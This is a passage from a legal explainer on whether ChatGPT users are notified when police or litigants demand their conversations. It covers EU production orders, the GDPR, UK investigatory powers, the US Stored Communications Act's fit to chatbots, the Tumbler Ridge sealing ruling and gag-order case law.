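The company must take the necessary measures to ensure the "confidentiality, secrecy and integrity" of the order, and a breach can bring a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It is hard to see how a company could email a suspect about an order while keeping the order secret, although the article does not expressly forbid telling the user and could be read as a rule about data security. Given the possible fine, a cautious company would probably stay silent.

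This matters to ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, whom OpenAI Ireland serves under Irish law. OpenAI promises to notify them before disclosure unless the law prohibits notice. If the secrecy rule counts as a prohibition, OpenAI would not notify a user in Lyon before disclosure, and the user would have to wait for the French authorities to contact them.

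It is unclear whether the regulation covers ChatGPT. Its recitals exclude services whose users can communicate only with the provider, which seems to describe a chatbot. But the regulation also covers services that store or process data for their users if storage is a "defining component". OpenAI could argue that people use ChatGPT to get answers and that saved history is an extra, while a prosecutor could point out that the service keeps every conversation until the user deletes it.

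If the regulation doesn't apply, foreign police generally have to go through the Irish authorities, as OpenAI's policy from January 2026 already requires. Irish police need an order authorized by an Irish judge either way, because the regulation covers only cross-border demands. OpenAI's promise of prior notice would then apply unless Irish law or a court order prevented it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the company to tell the user, but only if the user asks. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to know who has received it, and the company normally has a month to answer. A user could therefore ask OpenAI Ireland whether the police had demanded their chats.

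A user who asks for this information under the GDPR's right of access might not get a full answer. The GDPR's definition of "recipient" leaves out public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry, so the right to know who received the data may not cover the police. The user could still argue that the company's record of the demand is their personal data. Article 23 also allows national laws to restrict the right of access where this is necessary and proportionate to protect interests such as criminal investigations or national security. Ireland has used this power in its Data Protection Act 2018. The right of access may therefore be most useful after an investigation has ended, when there is less reason for secrecy, but few users would think to ask.

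### The United Kingdom

British surveillance law makes secrecy the default. Section 57 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* forbids telecommunications operators to reveal that an interception warrant exists, what it contains or what they did to comply with it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Section 132 imposes the same secrecy for equipment interference warrants, which authorize hacking, and the section called *Offence of making unauthorised disclosure* makes knowing violations a crime.

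A separate offense covers communications data, roughly the British term for non-content data. Under section 82, a telecommunications operator can't tell a person, without reasonable excuse, that an authority has demanded such data about them. The penalty is up to two years in prison. The authority's permission counts as a reasonable excuse and is the surest one. An American provider, by contrast, may tell the user unless a court has ordered it not to. It is unclear whether a chatbot company counts as a telecommunications operator.

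The Act contains one narrow duty to tell people about surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees these powers, must inform a person of a serious error that affected them if it is in the public interest for them to know. The duty does not cover people whom the authorities watched lawfully.

British ChatGPT users get their service from OpenAI's American company, so British police may need to obtain user data from the United States. The *Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019* lets a British judge order a company abroad to produce stored data, usually within seven days, if the other country has a suitable agreement with the UK. The United States has had one since 2022. The judge may not order the company to hand over legally privileged material or most confidential health or counseling records. Section 8 lets the judge forbid the company to reveal the order,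 but the order must state when the ban ends. This is closer to the American approach, though the Act doesn't require anyone to notify the user afterward.

American law makes an exception to court gag orders for countries with these agreements. A provider under such an order may tell a qualifying foreign government that American investigators want the messages of one of its citizens or residents, but it can't tell the person concerned.

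### Who has to tell the user

The American rows assume that the Stored Communications Act covers the service.

| Demand | Who must tell the user? | When? | Who may delay or prevent notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena for content | The government | Before disclosure | A senior official, for up to 90 days at a time |
| US 2703(d) order for content | The government | Before disclosure | A court, for up to 90 days at a time |
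| US demand for non-content data | Nobody | No duty | A court can gag the provider |
| US warrant served on a provider | Nobody | No duty | A court can gag the provider |
| California warrant | The state or local agency | When it carries out the warrant | A court, for up to 90 days at a time |
| California emergency request | The state or local agency | Within three court days | A court, for up to 90 days at a time |
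| US federal civil subpoena, user not a party | Nobody under Rule 45 | No duty | A court |
| EU production order | The issuing authority | Without undue delay | The issuing authority, under national law |
| EU preservation order | Nobody | No duty | The provider must keep the order confidential |
| Any demand, if an EU user makes a GDPR access request | The provider, within limits | Normally within a month of the request | National law can restrict access |
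| UK interception or hacking warrant | Nobody | No duty | The Act makes disclosure by the operator a crime |
| UK demand for communications data | Nobody | No duty | The operator needs a reasonable excuse, such as the authority's permission |
| UK overseas production order | Nobody | No duty | A judge can gag the provider until a stated time |

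## Does the American law on stored email cover chatbot conversations?

The American rules described so far apply to chatbot conversations only if the Stored Communications Act covers them, which courts have yet to settle. The Act applies only to two categories of service, which Congress defined in 1986, and a chatbot fits awkwardly into both. If it belongs to neither, the Act doesn't protect users, but the government also can't use it to stop the provider from telling them about a demand.

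### The two categories

The first category is the electronic communication service, which gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Email and text messaging are the usual examples. The second is the remote computing service, which offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Congress had in mind the companies with large computers to which many businesses sent their records in 1986.

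The same company can fall into both categories. Donovan Estrada, a Denver lawyer, cites *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010) as an example in *From Prompt to Production* (*Colorado Lawyer*, 2026). In that case, a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as electronic communication services for messages the recipient hadn't opened, and as remote computing services for opened ones. Critics such as Hinz (2012), in *A Distinctionless Distinction*, have long argued that the division doesn't work.

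Congress defined the "contents" of a communication as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning." Prompts and replies have meaning, but it is unclear whether an exchange with a company's own chatbot is the kind of communication, on the kind of service, that the Stored Communications Act protects.

The words of the first category, electronic communication service, fit ChatGPT because its users send prompts and receive replies, but they also fit almost any website. A passenger who books a flight online sends details and receives a confirmation, yet in 2005 a federal judge in New York held that running such a website did not make the airline JetBlue an electronic communication service.

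An email provider carries a message from one person to another, whereas a prompt goes only to the provider's own system. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the Act does not apply when the government gets records from a party to the communication. If OpenAI is the other party when Nora, the imaginary user, talks to ChatGPT, its log is like a letter whose recipient is free to show it to the police. The Act also allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the recipient, so OpenAI could in theory consent on its own behalf.

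The law's definition of storage may also exclude saved chats. An electronic communication service has to protect content only while it is in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to the recipient or storage for backup. A saved chat has already arrived, and the provider's copy is often the only one. In *Hately v. Watts* (2018), a case about emails, a federal judge in Virginia read this definition narrowly. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2019 and held that emails the user had already opened were still in electronic storage.

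The second category suits a chatbot better, because the provider processes the prompt and stores the result. The Act protects material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, which fairly describes a chatbot's reply. But the Act covers this material only if the provider holds it solely to give the customer storage or processing, and has no authority to access it to provide any other service. Chatbot companies also use conversations to improve their models, so this condition is probably the most serious obstacle to coverage.

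### The case for coverage

*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) gives the fullest argument that the Act applies. Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado also directed Google's law enforcement and information security work for 13 years. They argue that a communication doesn't need a second person, which would answer the objection that a chatbot user has nobody at the other end. They infer from the legislative history that Congress defined the term broadly because it knew people would upload data for their own use, to store it or have a computer process it. On their reading, a prompt sent to an AI service for processing is therefore the contents of an electronic communication.

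Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, adds an argument from case law in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a lecture she gave at Harvard Law School in March 2026. She points out that someone who visits a website exchanges data with a computer, and that courts have readily called those transmissions electronic communications for over 20 years. Judges have disagreed more about which parts are contents, but they have included search engine queries and information entered into forms. Pfefferkorn concludes that prompts qualify, and that the chatbot's replies do too, whether text, images or video.

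The website rulings support the claim that a prompt has contents in the legal sense, but a court would still have to find that the company receiving it belongs to one of the two categories, and the JetBlue decision shows that this doesn't follow automatically. Colorado Lawyer also cites *Frank v. Gaos*, a class action that accused Google of passing users' search queries to other websites, and treats its settlement as recognition that the Act protects those queries. But a settlement creates no legal rule, and when the case reached the Supreme Court in 2019, the justices sent it back for lower courts to consider whether the users had suffered a harm that entitled them to sue, without deciding what the Act covers.

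Lawyers in the field mostly expect courts to find that the Act covers chatbot conversations. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarizes a panel at a 2026 conference of privacy professionals, where the speakers agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories. They conceded that the "technical and outdated definitions" might lead a court to decide otherwise. Perkins Coie, a law firm, has represented Meta in a dispute over the Act, so it isn't neutral, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the doubts. Pell and Salgado went further in a Brookings commentary, *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), which names OpenAI alongside Google, Meta and Verizon as a provider subject to the 1986 law. Yet their proposed reforms include a new definition of "processing services", which suggests that the present wording could be clearer.

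The government has also acted as if the Act applies. The application for a 2025 federal warrant to OpenAI cited it, although Pfefferkorn warns that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email. *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes a stalking case in which the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The case shows that the FBI thought it wise to get a warrant, but the warrant is still sealed, so the law the FBI relied on is unknown.

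In criminal investigations, neither investigators nor the AI company has much reason to contest that the Act covers chatbot conversations. The Act lets investigators make preservation requests, seek gag orders and use warrants that reach companies in other states. It gives the company a familiar procedure and a defense against lawsuits if it complies in good faith. The user might want to contest coverage but usually doesn't know about the demand. This may be why the question has come up mainly in disputes where someone other than the government wants the messages.

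### Providers that use the messages themselves

In one such dispute, Adrian Pina was awaiting trial in San Diego County on a charge of murdering his brother Samuel. His lawyer subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's messages and posts, hoping to show that Samuel was violent. The companies argued that the Act forbade them to comply. In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not restrict the companies, because they could access their customers' information and use it for their own business. The court ordered them to give the material to the trial judge, who would decide what Pina could see.

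The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to ChatGPT. According to Colorado Lawyer, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies to improve quality and safety, and users can opt out. If the California judges were right, protection might depend on a privacy setting, since a user who had opted out could argue more convincingly that OpenAI held the chats only to store and process them.

Pell and Salgado (2024) argued in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the decision upset decades of settled understanding. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla urged the California Supreme Court to overrule it. They argued that users reasonably expect providers not to pass on their messages, even though providers can access them in storage. This is a strong argument about consequences, because so many online services use their customers' data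 in some way that, if the decision stood, the Act would protect very little. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because Congress made protection depend on why a remote computing service holds the data.

The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the case. *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a page on the appeal by the law firm GMSR, lists the written arguments as complete since January 2025 and shows no decision. In the meantime, the appeals ruling binds no other court, and federal judges can interpret the Act for themselves whatever the California courts decide.

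Even if the Act covers chatbots, user consent could weaken it. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI argued that a woman suing it had accepted terms of use and a privacy policy that told users their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". The Act permits disclosure with the user's lawful consent. If accepting those terms counted as consent to any disclosure, the Act's ban would protect almost no ChatGPT users.

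### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, but she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California.

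Van Rootselaar's chat logs were already in the court's files under seal, and OpenAI wanted to keep them secret. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the defendants had not given the specific, compelling reasons required to keep court records from the public. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a blanket request for secrecy especially inappropriate because the magazine Mother Jones had already described many of the conversations.

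Corley set December 8 for the release. She let the parties withhold passages with tactical advice about explosives and other weapons, as the plaintiffs had asked. She refused their request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because the case is largely about how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act to justify secrecy. Corley answered that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She dismissed the privacy law argument as a "vague reference" and found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

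The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported that the court had rejected OpenAI's claim that federal communications privacy law applied to Van Rootselaar's accounts. As CP24 describes it, Corley found only that OpenAI hadn't proved this claim, which it had to do because it wanted the records sealed. That doesn't settle whether the Act covers chatbots. Another company, or OpenAI itself with better evidence about how it stores and uses chats, could still persuade a judge that the Act applies. Other judges also don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

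The ruling has some practical importance. Lawyers who want chat logs will cite it, and providers can no longer assume that a court will treat the logs as covered. Earlier in the year, Colorado Lawyer had found no reported decision directly on the question, so even a brief finding will attract attention.

Corley also observed that the requests had been pending for more than a month and that "no British Columbia entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest". Van Rootselaar was dead and could not object. Other people who appear in her chats might have wanted to, but they could object only if they knew that the logs mentioned them and that a court was about to release the logs. The lawsuits were in the news, so some of these people may have known. In a less famous case, people might not object only because nobody had told them.

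### What would change without the Act

The Act both restricts providers and gives the government powers over them, so a ruling that it doesn't cover chatbots would help users in some ways and hurt them in others.

| Situation | If the Act covers the chatbot | If it does not | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider wants to volunteer chats | It needs one of the Act's exceptions | No comparable general federal ban | Worse |
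| A party to a lawsuit subpoenas the provider for chats | The provider must refuse | Ordinary subpoena rules apply | Worse |
| Police demand chats | They need a warrant in practice | They need whatever the Fourth Amendment requires | Worse, unless courts extend the amendment to chats |
| Police demand detailed non-content records | They need a 2703(d) order | A subpoena may be enough | Worse |
| An agency asks the provider to preserve data | The provider must keep it | The request has no force under the Act | Better |
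| The government wants the provider to keep quiet | A court can issue a gag order under section 2705(b) | The government needs another legal basis | Better |

If the Act does not cover chatbots, the loss of its ban on voluntary disclosure would affect the most people. The Act lets a provider volunteer the content of messages only in certain cases, including emergencies, consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, and messages the provider came across inadvertently that appear to concern a crime (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*). The paper uses the emergency exception as a benchmark for judging companies' own reports to police, but leaves open whether the Act applies to chatbots.

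If the law on stored email doesn't cover chatbot conversations, a company could give them to the police on weaker suspicion, or sell them. Its privacy policy, consumer protection law and state privacy laws would still restrict it. The Fourth Amendment probably would not, because it binds only the government. According to Brookings, Jim Dempsey, who works on surveillance law, thinks the amendment may not regulate government purchases of location data or a provider's choice to volunteer it. A promise to notify users of legal demands wouldn't help either, because a company that volunteers data has received no demand.

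The change to civil subpoenas would do more to reduce notice to users. A California appeals court found civil subpoenas to service providers unenforceable under the Act in 2006, and a federal court in Virginia quashed one to AOL in 2008. Litigants therefore have to ask the user for the messages. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the Act did not stop a federal court from ordering the city to authorize the release of text messages held by a pager company, because the city controlled them. For the same reason, Colorado Lawyer advises lawyers to request chats from the opposing party and not from the provider. The user may have to hand over the chats, but knows about the request and can object.

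Suppose a shop damaged in the warehouse fire sues the company that ran the fire alarm, and the alarm company wants Nora's chats to show that the fire was arson. Nora is not a party to the case. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the alarm company has to go to Nora for them, and she can hire a lawyer. If it doesn't, the alarm company can send the subpoena to OpenAI, and federal rules don't require anyone to tell her. She would depend entirely on OpenAI's qualified promise to notify users in civil cases.

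This change would help some people, including defendants like Pina. When the trial judge in Pina's case asked whether the companies would have fought a demand from the police, their lawyers said they would have complied with a valid search warrant. Defendants can't get search warrants, so under the Act the prosecution can get messages from a provider that the defense can't. Pell and Salgado want to keep the ban but add a narrow route for defendants seeking evidence of their innocence. That seems better than removing every user's protection to help a few defendants.

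The panel that Perkins Coie summarized argued that the Fourth Amendment requires police to get a warrant for chat logs regardless of the Act. They relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for seven or more days of phone location records, even though the phone company held them. They argued that chat logs are even more revealing than location records, and that chatbots are becoming as indispensable as phones. But they thought a court might find less expectation of privacy where a user's data passes through outside plug-ins or several layers of AI agents, and they accepted that the constitutional question was still open.

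If courts rejected that argument and the Act didn't apply either, a grand jury subpoena could be enough to obtain the chats themselves. Customers would also lose the right to be notified by the government of such a subpoena and the right to sue a provider for breaking the Act's disclosure rules. They might gain slightly, because investigators might have to seek a warrant from a more distant court. The Act lets a judge in Maine, for example, issue a warrant for data held by a company in California, but an ordinary federal warrant generally has to come from the district where the property is.

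If the law doesn't cover chatbot providers, the clearest gain for users would be in gag orders. Section 2705(b) lets courts silence only electronic communication services and remote computing services. To silence a provider that is neither, prosecutors would need another source of authority, such as the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A judge might well accept that authority, but the government would have to justify an unusual request instead of making a routine one. Until it succeeded, OpenAI would be free to tell Nora about the detective's warrant.

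## How can a court forbid a company to tell the user, and when do such orders fail?

When the Stored Communications Act applies, a provider may tell its users about a legal demand unless a court orders it not to. Providers have contested these gag orders in court for about a decade. Judges have mostly rejected their free speech arguments, but in 2025 an appeals court overturned an order because the judge who signed it had not made a finding the Act requires. Prosecutors have also lifted gag orders during disputes.

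### What section 2705(b) requires

Only a government agency can ask for a gag order under section 2705(b), so a company that subpoenas someone's account details for a lawsuit can't use it. The agency must be serving a warrant, subpoena or court order under the Act, and must be allowed to skip or delay notifying the customer itself. Almost every demand investigators make today meets these conditions. A preservation request doesn't, so if the Ohio detective asks OpenAI to keep a copy of the chats of Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, a court can't use section 2705(b) to stop OpenAI from telling her.

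The judge hears only from the agency. According to a 2023 opinion by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the judge "shall enter" the order after finding "reason to believe" that notice will result in at least one of five harms. These are danger to someone, flight, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, and other serious jeopardy to an investigation or undue delay of a trial. The same harms let the government delay its own notice.

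Because of the word "shall", a judge who finds reason to believe that notice will cause one of these harms is not supposed to refuse. Prosecutors could say that notice would jeopardize almost any investigation that the suspect doesn't yet know about. But the judge must have reason to believe that harm *will* result, not merely that it might.

The section sets no time limit on orders. An order lasts "for such period as the court deems appropriate", which can be indefinitely. The section also gives providers no express procedure for objecting. In a 2025 case the Justice Department argued that X (formerly Twitter) therefore had no right to ask a court whether a gag order complied with the Act. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the point because the department had raised it too late, but the judges were skeptical. The department's view seemed to mean that nobody could ever get such a review.

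### The free speech objection

A gag order forbids speech in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint, and it singles out one subject, the existence of the demand. American courts presume that both kinds of restriction violate the First Amendment. They usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the order serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The government loses if a less restrictive alternative would work almost as well.

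Appeals courts disagree about whether gag orders call for such a strict test. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit assumed without deciding that they do. It noted that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had taken a milder view in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), a case about national security letters. That court reasoned that companies receiving demands, unlike public speakers or people who distribute literature or show films, don't customarily want to express something. That reasoning was more persuasive in 2008 than it is now, since most large providers have promised to notify their users.

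Gag orders with an end date have survived even strict scrutiny, so the choice of test has mattered less than one might expect. Judges accept that the government has a compelling interest in keeping an ongoing criminal investigation secret. They also give less protection to information that a company has only because the government gave it, and they point out that the company can still criticize gag orders in general.

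Orders with no end date are more vulnerable to challenge. The D.C. Circuit cited a 2000 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit saw "substantial constitutional questions" in such orders, and a 2015 decision in which a federal court in California ruled that the Act requires "some limit less than infinity".

The First Amendment objection belongs to the company because the company wants to speak. Nora's interest in hiring a lawyer before the police read her chats counts only indirectly, as a reason for OpenAI to send her the message. If a provider doesn't care about sending it, no one challenges the gag order, because the user can't object to an order she doesn't know about.

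### Microsoft's lawsuit and the Justice Department's limits

Microsoft sued the government in 2016, arguing that indefinite gag orders were unconstitutional. In 2017, a federal judge in Seattle let the free speech claim go ahead but dismissed the Fourth Amendment claim because Microsoft could not assert its customers' rights. That October, the Justice Department advised prosecutors to seek gag orders of no more than a year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

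The limit now seems to be three years. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, gave that figure in an August 2026 debate (Congressional Record, *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, 2026). He didn't say whether it applies to each order or to the total with renewals. He called the policy "totally voluntary" and said the department could rescind, suspend or ignore it. The policy also doesn't bind state and local police, so the detective investigating Nora could still ask an Ohio judge for an order with no end date.

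A time limit on a gag order doesn't make prosecutors explain why they need secrecy. According to Microsoft's *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance*, the Justice Department's Inspector General found that prosecutors in a leak investigation from the first Trump administration had justified their gag orders with boilerplate that contained no facts about the case. They also hadn't told the court that some of the accounts belonged to members of Congress. Courts renewed the orders for years, sometimes after the investigation was public and the people concerned were no longer targets.

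### The warrant for Donald Trump's account

On January 17, 2023, Special Counsel Jack Smith's office obtained a search warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account and a 180-day gag order. Smith was investigating attempts to interfere with the transfer of power after the 2020 election. The judge found reason to believe that if Trump knew of the warrant, he could destroy evidence, change his behavior or alert confederates.

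Twitter didn't dispute the warrant, but on February 1, after the deadline for the data had passed, it told the government it would hand over nothing until the court had ruled on the gag order. It argued that Trump might want to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential, and that he couldn't do so in time unless he knew about the warrant before disclosure. Other users could want prior notice for a similar reason, for example if their accounts contain messages to a lawyer.

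The judge refused to wait, and on February 7 held Twitter in contempt and set a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter finished handing over the data on February 9, 51 hours late. The court counted this as three days, so the fine came to $350,000 ($50,000 plus $100,000 plus $200,000).

The D.C. Circuit upheld both the gag order and the fine in July 2023. It also agreed that the judge could enforce the warrant before resolving the challenge to the gag order, because the two orders were separate and followed different legal standards. The trial judge had worried that any provider could otherwise delay any warrant by objecting on the basis of "slivers of knowledge" about an investigation. That concern is fair because a provider sees little of the evidence. But enforcing the warrant first means that a provider may defeat a gag order too late to notify the user before handing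 over the data.

Twitter argued that the public already knew about Smith's investigation, so "the cat [was] out of the bag". The appeals judges answered that the public didn't know about this warrant, which showed that a judge had found probable cause to believe Trump's account contained evidence of a crime.

Less reassuringly, the gag order originally cited a risk that Trump would flee from prosecution, a ground the government later acknowledged it had included by mistake. The judge accepted this ground after hearing only from the government, but didn't rely on it when Twitter challenged the order.

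On June 20, 2023, while the appeal was pending, the government asked the court to let Twitter tell Trump, because more had become public about the investigation. The judge agreed the same day, more than four months after the government received the data. Twitter, by then called X Corp., asked the Supreme Court to review the appeals ruling (X Corp., 2024), but the justices declined.

### A gag order for subpoenas that didn't exist yet

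Twitter had also argued in the Trump case that the gag order didn't meet the Act's own requirements, but it raised the point too late for the D.C. Circuit to consider. X made a similar argument in its next case and won.

In December 2023 federal prosecutors in Washington asked a magistrate judge for a gag order that they could attach to any subpoena for user records in one investigation over the following year. They didn't present any particular subpoena. The judge signed the order the same day, with two lines of explanation. It let prosecutors gag the recipient of a subpoena once they had decided for themselves that disclosing that subpoena would cause harm.

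In January 2024, prosecutors attached a nondisclosure order to a grand jury subpoena for the records of two X users. According to X, both were former FBI agents who had testified to Congress that the bureau targeted certain groups for political reasons (Reason, 2025).

The D.C. Circuit ruled for X on July 18, 2025. The Act allows a gag order only if the court finds reason to believe that disclosure will cause harm, and this finding has to apply to every subpoena the order covers. A judge can easily make that decision for a single subpoena, but this order covered subpoenas issued over the next year for any account with any provider. During that year, the public might learn of the investigation, which could make secrecy pointless, or police might arrest the suspect, who could then no longer flee. Prosecutors might also want the records of people who had played only a minor part. The magistrate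 judge addressed none of this and instead cited the number of subpoenas expected and the burden of applying separately for each. The appeals judges concluded that the order seemed to have "outsourced" the court's decision to the government.

The appeals judges called their holding narrow. A judge can still issue a single gag order covering several existing subpoenas, or perhaps a category of future ones, if the findings match the range of subpoenas covered. The appeals judges doubted that anyone could make adequate findings for a future order as broad as this one, but didn't rule it out. They also didn't decide the First Amendment question. The law firm Paul Weiss thinks the decision may lead some courts to examine open-ended orders more closely.

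The ruling would probably not help Nora, because her case involves only one warrant, and the judge who reads the detective's statement can make the finding about secrecy at the same time. The ruling matters more in large grand jury investigations. A provider that receives a subpoena with a gag order can now ask whether a judge considered that subpoena, or at least that kind of subpoena, before forbidding notice.

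The secrecy for the two X users had already ended when the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government had asked a judge to cancel the gag order soon after X filed its first appeal brief, and the order had been in force for about six months. The court decided the case anyway because the government was likely to seek similar orders again. Both this gag order and the one about Trump's account therefore ended, or were loosened enough to allow notice, at the government's request. It isn't clear whether the appeals influenced those requests.

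### Telling someone other than the user

Gag orders usually forbid a provider to tell anyone about a demand, not just the user. Some providers have therefore suggested telling a trusted person who could protect the user's or the organization's legal interests while keeping the demand secret.

Courts have been unreceptive to proposals that a provider notify someone it chooses. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, called such a proposal "unworkable" in 2020 because a judge would have to assess whether that person could be trusted. The D.C. Circuit gave the same reason for rejecting Twitter's suggestion that it notify Trump's representatives. In January 2026, a California court also rejected Microsoft's First Amendment argument in a case over a University of Southern California email account.

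The worry that a go-between can't be trusted is reasonable when that person works for the suspect, as Trump's representatives did. It is weaker for a university official, who has no obvious loyalty to a student under investigation and may want to protect the university's own confidential material. This will also matter for chatbots, because employers and universities provide accounts for their staff and students. If a judge allowed notice to the organization, the organization could object before disclosure, but the person whose conversations the police want to read could not.

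### Sealed applications

After a gag order ends and a provider tells the user about a demand, the user may want to know why the court required secrecy. Another D.C. Circuit decision, from February 3, 2026, makes the reason hard to learn when a grand jury was involved.

In a 2017 grand jury investigation concerning Jason Foster, then chief investigative counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, prosecutors subpoenaed Google and obtained a series of gag orders. Google later told Foster about the subpoena, and Empower Oversight, a watchdog group, asked the courts to unseal the government's applications for the gag orders. A trial judge released parts of the record but kept most of the applications secret, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. It held that the federal rule on grand jury secrecy, Rule 6(e), covers applications that would reveal the substance, scope or targets of an investigation. The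 secrecy continued even though the investigation had closed long before and the press had reported on it.

Rosen and Sujeeth (2026), in *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*, compare this decision with the 2025 ruling for X. Courts now expect judges to make specific findings before imposing a gag order, but the public may never be able to check whether they did. The two lawyers, one of them a former federal prosecutor, conclude that the best chance to challenge secrecy is when the order arrives, and at that point only the provider knows about it.

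The D.C. Circuit justified the secrecy partly by saying that publicity could damage the reputations of people whom prosecutors investigate but never charge. That is a good reason not to publish the file on someone like Nora without asking her, but a much weaker reason to keep it from her if she wants to see it.

### LinkedIn and the journalists

A gag order stops a provider from warning users, but the provider can still fight the demand. LinkedIn did so in 2026 in a case about journalists.

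Judge Elizabeth Hanes of the federal district court in eastern Virginia issued a section 2703(d) order for the LinkedIn records of several journalists. The government was looking for the source of classified information in an article about a secret American military operation abroad. *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records* (Katz, 2026) describes the records as 18 months of communications metadata, which are non-content data. The government also obtained a gag order. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, listed the appeal as one of its efforts to change or cancel gag orders.

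The Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Virginia, heard arguments on September 15 and ruled unanimously on November 10. The journalists had reported on nearly 1,000 stories in those 18 months, according to *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications in leak probe* (Kunzelman, 2026), an Associated Press report. The order would have exposed every confidential source they had communicated with on LinkedIn, whatever the subject. The appeals judges found it "substantially overbroad" and told Hanes to narrow it, but refused LinkedIn's request to quash it entirely. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported LinkedIn in the case, Hanes must weigh the government's national security interest against the First Amendment's protections for the press.

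The ruling concerned how much data the government could get, and the Associated Press report mentions no change to the gag order. It may still be the most useful decision so far for users who aren't told about a demand for their data. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that a court shouldn't approve a demand just because the provider could easily compile the records. If ease of compliance were the only test, a provider with good software could hardly ever object, however much the demand revealed about its users.

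The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argued that providers must be able to raise their users' interests because often nobody else can. Even after a gag order on a demand for non-content data expires, the user depends on the provider to tell them about the demand. Going to court afterwards can't undo the disclosure, and the Fourth Circuit doesn't exclude evidence from trial for violations of the Act. The ACLU also noted that the major American cellphone companies don't notify customers of government requests.

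The LinkedIn case contrasts oddly with the 2010 Twitter order in the WikiLeaks investigation, which came from the same district court. The Twitter users had notice and still lost, while the appeals court protected much of the journalists' data despite a gag order, because LinkedIn was willing to pay for an appeal. The journalists' claim was probably stronger, since their confidential sources were at risk and the Twitter users had made many of their associations public. A provider's promise to notify users doesn't help them while a gag order lasts, so they depend on the provider to object on their behalf.

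### National security letters

The FBI can attach a gag to a national security letter without asking a judge first. A senior official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, and the company must then keep the letter secret.

If the company objects, the government must ask a court within 30 days to uphold the gag. This gives the company a clearer way to challenge secrecy than section 2705(b) does, although no judge reviews the gag before it takes effect. The FBI must also review whether the gag is still necessary when the investigation closes, and three years after the investigation began if it is still open.

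### The NDO Fairness Act

The House of Representatives passed the NDO (nondisclosure order) Fairness Act, which would rewrite section 2705(b), on August 31, 2026. Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, sponsored it with Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat.

Fitzgerald's main example was Jack Smith's investigation, in which phone companies received subpoenas for the call records of members of Congress. Gag orders kept the companies from telling the members for nearly two years. According to Microsoft, the government hadn't told the judge whose phone numbers they were. Raskin defended Smith, saying that the subpoenas covered only four days around the attack on the Capitol and excluded the content of the calls, and that secrecy made sense because Trump had a habit of pressuring witnesses. Raskin supported the bill anyway, because a judge can now rely on boilerplate to issue a gag order that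 never ends.

The *NDO Fairness Act of 2026*, a Senate version of the House bill from Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Mike Lee, differs mainly in what happens when a provider objects.

| | Section 2705(b) now | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long can a gag order last? | No limit | 90 days, or one year in child exploitation cases | Same as House |
| Can a court extend it? | No rule | Yes, by up to 90 days at a time, with new written findings | Same as House |
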